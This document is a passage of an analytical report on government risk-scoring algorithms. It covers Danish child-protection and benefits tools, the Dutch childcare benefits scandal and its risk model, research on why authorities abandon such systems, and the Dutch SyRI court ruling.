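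The tool's scores can also affect the outcomes used to judge them. If a high score persuades a social worker to intervene, the intervention counts as maltreatment and the score looks correct. The auditors recommend that no municipality use Decision Support, and that nobody try the second version on real notifications before an independent audit.

### Sorting the mail

The two municipal projects that began in 2019 were deliberately much smaller. Ratner and Schrøder call them X and Y to protect their anonymity.

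Municipality X received about 7,000 notifications a year by email and wanted an algorithm to mark those that needed an urgent response. With Gladsaxe in mind, its staff prepared answers for the press. After the criticism of Decision Support they also worried about automation bias, so they ran the algorithm in shadow mode. Social workers saw its classifications only at weekly meetings, after they had decided which cases to handle first. An evaluation found that accuracy was rather low and that staff did not trust the tool. The municipality still kept it running in shadow mode to maintain the IT department's skills and the option of developing it further, though this had little obvious benefit for the families concerned.

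Municipality Y's project was even less ambitious. Its project manager wanted to avoid combining data from different departments and making predictions, which she saw as the mistakes of the others. Her algorithm only searched an inbox for notifications and marked those containing words that suggested urgency. The team called it "Naomi Notifications" and introduced it to staff as a new colleague who still had a lot to learn. Staff were supposed to correct it for three months, but they treated it as a search function and gave little feedback. A European court ruling on American cloud services then kept the municipality from extending it to other departments. The algorithm also started marking emails incorrectly. In 2022 a new manager asked what it cost, and the municipality decided that 40,000 kroner a year was too much for a tool that made no difference.

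Public criticism therefore worked as a kind of regulation, even for projects that the press never wrote about. It was quite effective at keeping risk scores away from families, but it was unwritten and depended on officials remembering Gladsaxe. It also did little to solve the problem Gladsaxe had started with, because an algorithm that finds urgent emails a little faster doesn't help a child nobody has emailed about.

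### The benefits agency carried on

Udbetaling Danmark, the national authority that pays out many Danish benefits, combines records about claimants and uses algorithms to select people for fraud investigations. The controversies over children do not seem to have restrained it much. The government clearly retreated once, when it withdrew a bill that would have let the agency use data on electricity consumption, which can indicate whether a home is empty or has more residents than the claimant declared. The withdrawal did not affect the agency's existing models.

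Amnesty International examined these models in *Coded Injustice* (2024), after an investigation that took more than two years, according to GIJN's *How We Did It*. It criticised the agency for monitoring people connected to claimants as well as claimants themselves, and for treating unusual households and foreign ties as reasons for suspicion. It concluded that the system risks discriminating against people with disabilities, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and marginalised racial groups. It also suggested that the system amounts to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits.

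If a benefit is only for people who live alone or who live in Denmark, an agency looking for fraud will naturally check who shares an address and who spends time abroad. But many honest people also have unusual arrangements. A married couple may live apart because one of them needs a flat adapted to a disability, and three generations may share a house because their family has always lived that way. When fraud is rare, most of the people flagged by such indicators will probably be honest people like these.

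The agency rejected the accusation, maintaining that its practices had a legal basis and were not social scoring (Hoosen, 2024). The Danish authorities also disputed specific parts of the findings, and Amnesty included their responses in its report. The agency's reply is about legality, but a lawful model can still wrongly flag one group far more often than another. Checking for this would require figures for each group, as in the Dutch student finance audit. Amnesty claims only a *risk* of discrimination, which is the most it can support without those figures.

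Job centres also had an algorithm for predicting unemployment risk, according to the Crown Princess Mary Center's brief. *Zetland* criticised the tool in 2021. A risk score is less obviously harmful to an unemployed person than a fraud investigation, but it can still affect how an official sees them and what help they get.

### The permission Gladsaxe never had

Gladsaxe failed because it lacked a legal basis, and other municipalities had the same problem. Legal advisers to the municipality of Copenhagen (Københavns Kommune) concluded that neither data protection law nor the Social Services Act allowed it to train or run one of its algorithms on personal data. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, holds that public bodies need a basis in national law to process personal data with AI, and that the more the processing intrudes on people, the clearer that basis must be. KL, the association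 of Danish municipalities, describes this position in *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a webinar presentation on the rules for AI in job services.

Rules that took effect on 1 February 2026, as part of a reform of employment services, give municipalities a legal basis for using AI on unemployed people's data and let each municipality choose its own tools. Job services, where an earlier risk score had been controversial, were therefore among the first areas to get a firm legal basis for new ones.

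The government also wanted a broader law. Its task force on AI had complained of unclear or outdated legal rules, and in February 2026 the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) published a draft law on AI and personal data in public administration. According to Küçüksu and Olsen, the government had to drop it when an election was called. A new draft followed on 14 September, with comments due by 12 October (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse*, 2026). The law would give public authorities a general legal basis to develop and use AI systems when they process personal data as part of their work.

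In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), the cybersecurity adviser David Ulrik Kristiansen called the draft law dangerous and warned that it invites illegal practice. The main complaint was that it did not set clear enough requirements for how humans should stay in control. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reports that Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, vice-chair of the social workers' union, saw possibilities in AI but warned about its spread through municipal casework. The law could speed up uses of AI ranging from paperwork to recommending the next step in a case. It was still pending on 28 October.

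A general permission to use AI on data would not necessarily revive the Gladsaxe model. That project needed to move records between departments without consent, and the permission would not by itself let an authority collect data it could not otherwise have. But a tool like Decision Support, which used records that social workers could already see, would be in a much stronger position, and the legal doubt that helped to stop it in 2022 might disappear.

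The municipalities have a reasonable case for the change. In its comments on a separate bill, KL argued that legal uncertainty has slowed the development of AI in municipalities, and much of that AI has nothing to do with profiling. A program that summarises meeting notes, for example, should not need its own law. But a broad law applies the same rules to that program and to risk scoring unless it carefully separates them. The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) raised a related objection to a bill on AI in elder care. It thought the bill gave the government too much power over the use of health data and other confidential information, and left parliament no control.

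### Do the checks meet the four tests?

The requirement for a legal basis is binding, and it did more than any other rule to keep risk scores out of Danish child protection. However, it did not provide supervision. Nobody had to examine the Gladsaxe model, because the municipality was not allowed to run it. Once parliament grants permission in advance, protection depends on the conditions attached to it, which is why the complaint about human control matters. The government had made softer promises before. Institut for Menneskerettigheder, the national human rights institute, noted that the government's AI strategy called for fair, responsible and transparent use when algorithms support decisions. Udbetaling Danmark's models show that such a promise leaves much room for dispute.

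Oversight is weaker on the question of who enforces the rules. The law in force, as published by Retsinformation, names supervisors for practices banned by the AI Act. KL complained that the draft of a new AI law did not specify which bodies, or how many, would supervise high-risk systems, which include those used in deciding access to benefits. It wanted the Agency for Digital Government to be the only supervisor for municipalities. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. That presumably refers to the parts of the AI Act that the existing law does not cover, since the Agency for Digital Government was already inspecting banned practices.

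The draft AI law would replace a law that covers only the rules in force since 2025 and would add provisions on high-risk systems, according to an official notice to parliament, *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag*. But some data matching may not count as AI, even though it can start a fraud investigation just as a trained model can. An example is a program that compares two address registers and lists the differences.

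The Agency for Digital Government finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026. Its announcement, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), concerns companies, including some in telemarketing. In November, Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reported that two public authorities had to answer questions about data protection and employees' rights in their use of AI. On 1 December, the data protection authority announced in Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that, after many reports of data breaches, it is concentrating on companies and authorities that unintentionally process personal data through publicly available AI tools, which is a different problem from an agency deliberately scoring its claimants.

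Outsiders have had to find out about the Danish risk scores for themselves, learning how Decision Support worked from journalists, a student and a freedom of information request. Two municipalities appear in the research only as X and Y, so parents cannot easily find out whether their child's notification went through one of those municipalities' algorithms. They could have found out from a mandatory public register.

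## How did a Dutch risk model and strict benefit rules ruin thousands of families?

The Dutch tax authority ran a risk model on real claims for childcare benefit from April 2013 to November 2019, unlike in Gladsaxe, where no family ever got a letter because of the municipality's model. Officials checked the claims with the highest risk scores and often demanded the whole benefit back when they found even a small mistake. Parents lost jobs and homes, and many spent years trying to find out what they had done wrong.

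*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims by June 2021, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The first figure estimates false accusations and the second counts people who asked for help, so neither can confirm the other. Social workers also removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

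### An advance that parents might have to repay

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. Parents pay the rest as their "own contribution". About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. The tax authority's benefits service pays the money in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and calculates the final amount later. The poorest parents therefore receive the largest sums and have the most to repay if something goes wrong.

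From 2005 to 2010, the service put paying on time before checking claims, which led to many wrong payments. According to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer), the attitude changed in the summer of 2010, when officials began to talk of systematic fraud. They singled out every parent who claimed more than €20,000 a year, under a rule they called "high benefit, high risk". The rule came from the supervision of businesses that pay turnover tax. Applied to parents, it mostly picked out those with the lowest incomes.

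In July 2010, an official suggested in a memo that the service could sort these claims further with a points system. The memo contained an example, which included the following:

| Fact about the claimant | Points |
|---|---|
| Any foreign nationality | +10 |
| Nigerian or Dominican nationality | +30 |
| Single parent | +5 |
| Lives in a high-risk postcode area | +10 |
| In debt restructuring | +50 |
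| Has assets | −50 |
| High average income | −50 |

The example in the memo shows that at least one official saw being foreign and being poor as signs of fraud three years before the tax authority had its model, though it does not prove that officials scored anyone this way.

### How the model chose claims

In 2012 the benefits service asked Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey how it could check claims before paying them, and chose Deloitte to design an approach. The most detailed description of the resulting model is a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The finance ministry wrote the letter under pressure, after Amnesty had criticised the model, but published more than seventy internal documents with it.

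Staff built the model in 2013 from claims that officials had already checked and found to be correct or incorrect. A program identified facts that were more common among the incorrect claims and the values at which those facts began to matter. For instance, mistakes might be more frequent when a family lived more than ten kilometres from its childcare. Facts that separated the two groups more clearly got more weight. The risk indicators included the type of childcare, the claimant's income, age and benefit debts, the number of children, and whether there was a partner. A small contribution by the family to its own childcare costs often added a lot to the score.

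Every month, before the service paid out, the model gave each draft decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials started with the highest-scoring claims and checked as many as they had time for. The cut-off therefore depended on staffing, and a claim that went unchecked in a busy month might have been checked in a quiet one. From 2014 to 2019, the model sent officials 26,054 childcare claims, or about 360 a month, and 66,828 rent benefit claims.

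The officials who reviewed these claims did not know the score or why a claim had been selected. Having no score to defer to gave them some protection against automation bias, but the service filed the work under the heading "high risk", so they may well have known that something had singled the claims out. They also could not tell parents what had raised the doubt. With nothing specific to look into, they could only check the whole claim against the legal requirements.

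The review could harm families before it ended. Parents with a new claim got no money until the review was over, sometimes several months later. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount without the increase they had requested, so a mother who had just started working more days had to pay for the extra childcare herself.

### Nationality and low income in the score

The model had an indicator called "Dutch citizenship yes/no", and "no" raised the score. The ministry said it included the indicator because staff had noticed more mistakes in claims by people without Dutch nationality, and because the model dated from the time of a fraud case involving Bulgarians. The second reason is less convincing because the 2010 memo shows that an official had thought of scoring nationality long before that case.

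*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, compares the childcare benefit claimants whom officials checked because of the model with all recipients of the benefit. The figures cover 2015 to 2019.

| | Checked because of the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Claimant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
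| Hours of work a month needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Years since the person got a citizen service number (median) | 2 | 28 |

The age of the number, in the last row, is a proxy. According to the model's documentation, officials included it to find out how long somebody had been in the country. People born in the Netherlands have usually had a number for most of their lives, while immigrants get one when they arrive. The ministry's analysts pointed out that claimants who differed on one characteristic would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group, because their other characteristics also indicated high risk. This supports the ministry's argument that nationality alone never led to a check. But it also means that deleting the nationality indicator, as the service did for childcare claims in October 2018, probably spared few of the people at the top of the list.

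Low income entered the score both directly and through the family's own contribution, which is small for poor families. LINDA. magazine reported that the ministry had confirmed the model had used low income as an indicator since at least March 2016, and that a higher income lowered the score. The ministry defended this by saying that poor families receive the highest benefits and can therefore run up the largest debts. That is a good reason to help them get their claims right early, which the ministry says was one of the model's aims, but it does not justify what officials did when they found a mistake.

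According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the risk model scored a person with Dutch and another nationality exactly the same as a person with only Dutch nationality, although Bouwmeester writes that it treated a second nationality as a risk indicator. Second nationalities did matter in other parts of the tax authority. The inquiry describes a fraud team searching the records for second nationalities, and the authority admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

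The inquiry committee also listed postcode area among the model's indicators, but the ministry's analysts wrote that no indicator could reveal where somebody lived. The accounts may differ because the model's documentation lists indicators that officials considered but never used.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating after a tip in April 2017, according to its decision on a fine. In July 2020 it reported that the tax authority had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without a legal basis, using nationality in the risk model, and searching by nationality when investigating suspected fraud. The benefits service could lawfully record whether a claimant was Dutch, because foreigners need a valid residence permit to get the benefit, but it could not lawfully use this fact to decide whom to suspect. The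 regulator called the practice discriminatory. The fine was €2.75 million, Computable reported. According to Nextens, the regulator's chair said that the tax authority had misled the investigators several times, which helps explain why the investigation took three years.

### How past checks shaped new scores

The service kept updating the model with new examples, including claims that officials had checked because the model had selected them. This can create a feedback loop, in which a model's earlier selections influence its later ones through the training data.

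The feedback loop between checks and the risk model becomes harmful if the checks produce false evidence. Checking one group more often does not by itself make the group look worse, since a model that compares error rates can allow for the number of checks. In an invented example, 10% of claims contain a real mistake, both among parents who easily understand official letters and among parents who don't. Officials write to 100 parents in each group to ask for documents, and find 10 real mistakes in each. Of the 90 parents in each group whose claims are correct, 9 in the first group and 36 in the second do not reply, and officials stop their benefits too. If the service records every stopped benefit as an incorrect claim, the error rate appears to be 19% among parents who understand the letters and 46% among those who don't.

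The model now gives much higher scores to parents who struggle with the letters, and all 200 of the next month's checks go to them. Officials find 20 real mistakes, and another 72 parents do not reply. Together these make 92 "incorrect" claims out of 200, or 46% again. The model looks accurate, although its selections contain no more real mistakes than a random choice would. Nobody checks the other parents, so no new evidence can correct the error.

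The benefits service's own count for 2014 to 2019, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that officials sent letters asking for evidence about 18,306 childcare claims and got no documents back in 7,946 cases. The ministry admitted that officials had wrongly corrected benefits when parents had not sent documents or the service had not recorded them properly. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 63% of the childcare claims that the model selected, but this figure doesn't show how accurate the model was, because nobody knows how many of those claims contained a real mistake.

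The ministry had some evidence that the model could correct itself. Staff also trained it on randomly chosen claims, and the weight of the nationality indicator fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims by foreigners. So the loop did not simply push foreigners' risk scores higher and higher. But random checks only help if their results are right, and the claim of a parent who did not understand the letter would have counted as an error in a random check too. The weight may also have fallen because the age of the citizen number gave the model the same information.

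Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), found another feedback loop by applying engineering methods for analysing accidents in complex systems. The tax authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about people on the list and sent it to a caseworker, so they were checked more often and officials had more chances to find something. Until 2019 the authority also used the list to train and test risk models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* does not estimate how many people the loop harmed.

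### What one missed payment could cost

Until the end of 2019, the benefits service applied the rules strictly. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), officials could stop and reclaim the benefit if some information was missing or if parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Amnesty gives the example of a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider.

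In an invented example, a single mother has a net income of €1,700 a month and childcare costs of €10,500 a year. The benefit covers 96%, or €10,080, and she pays the other €420 in monthly instalments of €35. One month her washing machine breaks, and she skips that month's payment.

If the service adjusted the benefit in proportion, it would pay 96% of the €10,465 the provider received, which is €10,046.40, and she would owe €33.60. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes €10,080, 300 times as much. The official also stops the benefit for the coming months.

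| Per month | With the benefit | After the official stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | €1,700 | €1,700 |
| Rent and energy | €800 | €800 |
| Insurance, transport and phone | €350 | €350 |
| Food, clothes and everything else | €450 | €450 |
| Childcare | €35 | €875 |
| Left over | €65 | −€775 |

She cannot pay €875 for childcare, so she has to take her children out and may lose her job. Even if her income stays the same, repaying the debt at €65 a month would take almost 13 years. But she would probably not get a payment plan. According to Amnesty International, the authority automatically assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" when somebody it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, and then did not let them repay in instalments. The authority used this threshold to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

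The sums in the example are realistic. The average benefit among the childcare claims that the model selected was €9,971. After checking them, officials cut the benefit by an average of €4,488, counting the claims they left unchanged or raised. In a tenth of the cases the cut was more than €14,000. In 5,742 cases the benefit for the year before or after also changed.

One reason to be strict about the own contribution is that a parent who never pays it may have a sham arrangement with a childminder, in which they share the benefit and nobody looks after a child. Checking the payments is a simple way to detect this, but the rule treated a mother who was €35 short in the same way as a parent whose childcare did not exist.

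### Parents had to prove they were innocent

Parents had to show that they were entitled to the money. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, they often got no answer. Reviewers could have told them what was missing, even though they could not have explained why the model had selected the claim.

By law, officials first had to ask for missing information, then send a reminder, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some procedures they stopped it when they sent the reminder, and often they sent no reminder at all. Officials stopped the benefit in 10,181 of the childcare claims that the model selected, and in 6,699 of these they had asked for evidence but never sent a reminder. The law did not require a reminder if parents had answered in full, and some may have done so, but so many letters went unanswered that this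 is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

Only 1,559 of the 20,022 childcare claimants whom the model selected lodged an objection, and 200 went on to court. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service itself, sampled 600 of these claims and found that 67 parents had objected or asked for a revision, of whom 46 succeeded. Those who objected probably had stronger cases or better help than the others, but more than two-thirds of them succeeded, so many of the parents who never objected probably had a case too.

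### The courts and the missing hardship clause

Dutch social security laws usually contain a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. The government left this clause out of the 2005 law on income-related benefits. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had warned that the omission could lead to serious injustices. According to Bouwmeester, parliament paid little attention to what would happen to people who had to repay large sums. The government knew that estimates of income and hours would often be wrong, and decided that parents should bear the risk.

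For years the Council of State, acting as a court, held that the law obliged the benefits service to reclaim the full amount, and it overruled lower courts that read the law more leniently. The service could therefore say it was doing what the highest court required, while the judges could say they were applying the law parliament had passed. Both had a defensible reason not to change the practice, which helps explain why it lasted so long.

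In two judgments on 23 October 2019, the court changed its mind and held that the service could decide how much to reclaim and had to make sure the consequences were not out of proportion. The court apologised to the parents in 2021.

### Warnings and the demand for toughness

Officials had known about some of the problems since 2009, four years before the model was introduced. The Tweede Kamer committee found internal documents from that year describing a spreadsheet of people whose benefits the service had blocked. The list was out of date, the reasons for blocking people varied, and a suspicion of fraud was enough to block someone. Some people may have stayed blocked after sending in everything the service had asked for. In an August 2009 memo, staff told managers that there was little reason to suspect structural fraud, and that some colleagues could tell a case was wrong but could not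 depart from their instructions.

In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the model's use of nationality as an indicator. After an explanation from the service, the deputy accepted that the design was not discriminatory but warned that its effect could be. In 2013, 2015 and 2017 the national ombudsman published reports criticizing the treatment of benefit recipients. The service evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns several times, but it did not look properly at whom the model was selecting until an advisory committee asked in late 2019.

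Meanwhile, most politicians wanted a tougher approach. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register as residents and claim benefits for rent and health care. The resulting anti-fraud law passed both chambers unanimously within six months. The Council of State had warned that it would weaken claimants' legal position and that parliament was moving too fast. The state secretary for finance had warned that innocent people might suffer, but most members of parliament still called for stricter rules. The gangs had claimed other benefits, but the new law applied to childcare benefit too.

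The service was planning the model in 2012 and began using it in April 2013, before this law passed, which contradicts Bouwmeester's argument that the law paved the way for it. The scandal probably did more to change how officials treated the people the model selected. In mid-2013, the tax authority set up a fraud management team under its director-general, as the Belastingdienst (2024) later told parliament. It also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not a parent had cheated.

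### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model selected 20,022 childcare claimants from 2014 to 2019, and the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims when it published its count in January 2024. This is the best available figure for the harm connected with the model, but it includes people the model selected at some point who were harmed in another way. It is about a sixth of Bouwmeester's estimate of 26,000 falsely accused people. That comparison is rough, because the government and Bouwmeester define victims differently and the count leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete.

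There is no similar breakdown for the other victims. Some came to officials' attention through the "high benefit, high risk" rule, and others through the fraud team, which followed up tip-offs. Officials could treat all the parents who used the same childcare provider as suspects. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, one of the victims, told the inquiry that she later read in her file how officials had discussed the parents at her provider. She summed up their attitude as "no mercy, just everything to zero".

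Several divisions also entered risk signals in one central database under different standards, and Enbergs and colleagues found that caseworkers could not tell who had entered or changed a signal. They also describe a tick box called "1x1", which marked cases that needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre mistakenly believed that it meant proven fraud and refused those people a personal payment plan.

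The model was sometimes linked to these routes. In 2021 the Ministry of Finance told parliament that the benefits service's fraud investigations did not use the model, but it had to correct this in 2022. A screening team had added the risk scores to its assessments of fraud signals and could share them with investigators. Officials also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in enquiries about terrorist financing. The consultancy PwC concluded in 2023 that using the scores in work with other agencies had not directly led to cuts, though a high score may have made an official more suspicious.

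*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* gives the most direct comparison of the model with another way of selecting claims. Officials who had not worked on the model's selections examined 600 childcare claims that it had picked and 600 that the service had checked because the benefit was high. Two professors checked the design and the results. Excluding 100 claimants on each side who were all recognised victims, 146 of the 500 claimants selected by the model had become recognised victims, against 145 of 500 in the other group. Reviewers phoned the model's claimants, or their childcare providers, slightly more often. They also marked more of these claimants' files, 233 against 186, so that an official had to check every later change by hand.

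The study is good evidence that reviewers did not treat parents more harshly because the model had picked them. It does not show that the model did no harm, because the service had chosen to check everyone in both groups. A test of the model's effect would also have to include parents with similar claims whom nobody checked. Most of them presumably kept their benefit, including some who had missed a payment. The study also found no mention of nationality in the files, but people rarely write down their prejudices, and reviewers could see nationality in the system.

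### Did the algorithm do it, or the law?

Amnesty called its report on the affair *Xenophobic Machines*, though it made clear that the model was only one part of the story. Some legal scholars blame "draconic" legislation. The invented mother's case helps to separate the two explanations. Her expected loss is

chance of a check × chance that the check finds a fault × amount reclaimed.

Suppose the model gives her a 5% chance of being checked, random selection would give her a 1% chance, and officials find some fault in 60% of checks. Her expected loss is then €302 with the model and the all-or-nothing rule, €60 with random checks and the same rule, and €1 with the model and a proportional rule.

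Other percentages would change the figures, but the rule would still affect the size of the debts far more than the model would, because the rule multiplied them by 300. The model affected who had to pay them. With a fair rule, few families would have lost their homes, but checking foreigners more often would still have been unacceptable, and families with new claims would still have waited months for their money.

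The dates are also evidence that the algorithm was not the main cause. The first large recoveries with serious consequences for families came between 2008 and 2010, but the model did not exist until 2013. The service used the model only for provisional benefits, not for the final calculation after the end of the year, when it could also demand money back.

The text of the law that parliament passed does not fully explain the debts either. In October 2019 the court allowed proportional decisions by reading the existing law differently, and some scholars argue that officials and judges could have done so all along. No law required the service to leave out reminders or to presume intent above €3,000. The 2024 inquiry committee blamed parliament, the government and the courts together. The size of the debts was probably due mostly to the strict interpretation, which the tax authority and the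 court maintained for years after they had reason to doubt it.

### Exposure and resignation

In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and from 2018 the affair was national news. A few members of parliament kept asking questions, but the government often withheld documents because, it said, they contained officials' "personal opinions on policy". In November 2019 an advisory committee reported that the authority had been biased against parents, and by March 2020 it was clear that the problem was structural.

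The service stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because of discrimination. Its managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the GDPR. That month, parliament appointed a committee to investigate the affair. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appeared in December 2020 and concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

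Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. Parliament did not get a detailed description of the risk model until ten months later.

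## What makes governments stop a system, and do they correct its past decisions?

When authorities stop a system, the reason they give often surprises outsiders. The Dutch benefits service stopped using its risk model in 2019 because it needed the staff for a backlog of complaints. The Danish researchers behind Decision Support gave up live tests even though their legal adviser had confirmed they were lawful. Two studies have collected many such cases to find out why systems are usually stopped.

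### Two collections of cases

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They studied 12 of the systems more closely, with the help of 23 interviews. Authorities had dropped 3 of the 61 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 only after they had begun to use them. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition by the police. Only 17 of the 61 systems were for benefits or child protection.

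For each system, the researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to the decision.

| Recorded factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The authority's doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
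| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other, including companies that withdrew their product | 8 |

The factors add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, because a system can have more than one. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common factor, but this is partly based on the authorities' own explanations, and an agency accused of discrimination may prefer to announce that its tool did not work very well. Legal action includes bans passed by city councils, as in nine of the 19 cases.

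Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 campaigns differently, including 16 systems that were still in use despite the criticism and covering chatbots, hiring tools and social media as well as public services. They found cases through research articles, databases of AI incidents reported up to the end of 2023, and conversations with experts and activists. From these they picked cases with enough public information to build a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when no new themes came up.

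Johnson and colleagues describe six phases that a campaign against a system tends to go through. People first learn that the system exists or does harm (discovery). Critics then investigate it (diagnosis), spread what they have found (dissemination) and argue with the owner (dialogue), who decides what to do (decision). The last phase, death, covers winding down the system and any redress for the people it harmed. Phases can repeat or be missing. Denmark's Decision Support went through most of them. The researchers also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them, as is usually the case for benefit claimants.

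### Why the counts do not show causes

Redden and colleagues collected only systems that authorities had paused or cancelled. Journalists had investigated 24 of the 61, or 39%. Whether press investigations help to end systems also depends on the share investigated among similar systems that stayed in use, which is unknown because most governments did not publish lists of the systems they used. If that share were also 39%, the press would seem to have made no difference. If it were 2%, the press might have had a large effect, though journalists may also be drawn to failing systems that authorities would have dropped anyway.

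The method probably also overstates the importance of the press, because the researchers could only find cases that somebody had written about. An agency that quietly switches off a disappointing tool leaves little trace. The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete.

Johnson and colleagues can compare abandoned systems with some that survived. But they needed well-documented cases, so both groups probably include too many systems that drew press coverage. They write that highly visible criticism was much more likely to get a prompt response, but this is an impression from 40 hand-picked cases, not a measurement. They also suspect that the systems' owners had motives that public sources don't mention, such as money.

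Overlapping factors also make it hard to tell what stopped a system. Gladsaxe, one of the 12 cases that Redden and colleagues studied closely, involved intense press criticism, a loss of political support, a computer theft and the lack of a legal basis. Listing these factors cannot show that the missing legal basis would have been enough by itself to stop the system.

The two studies still include examples showing that a system can end without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited independent researchers to review its predictive policing software during a trial and then decided against using it. Neither study covers systems that governments have introduced or dropped since 2023, and there seems to be no later count, so evidence for that period has to come from individual cases.

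### In court: the SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (System Risk Indication), linked the records of several Dutch agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes its history. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with the living situation they had declared. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the linking of records into a closed environment known as the "black box", which ran until 2010. From January 2014 the law explicitly allowed SyRI. SyRI was therefore already a revival of earlier record linking when campaigners first challenged it.

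Two or more agencies could ask the minister for social affairs to run SyRI, usually on one neighbourhood. A processing agency replaced names with codes, joined the files and applied a risk model. According to the state, a person got points for each risk indicator that applied to them, and more points for facts that were less likely to occur by chance. One example of an indicator was a bank balance that had grown enormously within a year. Anyone who scored above a cut-off was a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate looked at the hits before the minister sent "risk reports" to the agencies. A report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

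A group of civil society organisations and two writers sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified.

The judges ruled against the law because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. They accepted most of the state's case, agreeing that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the amounts involved, including €153 million in social security fraud, were large enough to call for action. They had no objection in principle to linking files or using risk profiles.

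The judges ruled against SyRI mainly because of its secrecy. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might then adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree without self-learning software, which the judges could not check but assumed to be true for the purposes of the case. The secrecy also made it hard for people to contest a risk report or find out whether the state had used their data properly.

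The second reason was that the system could use so much data without an independent check. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each agency judged for itself whether a project needed its records. A national steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members came mostly from agencies with an interest in finding fraud.

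The court found a risk that SyRI could make biased connections based on low income or a migration background. Because the model was secret, nobody could tell whether the safeguards neutralised that risk. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It held that the state's use of the system only in so-called problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate, and it left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

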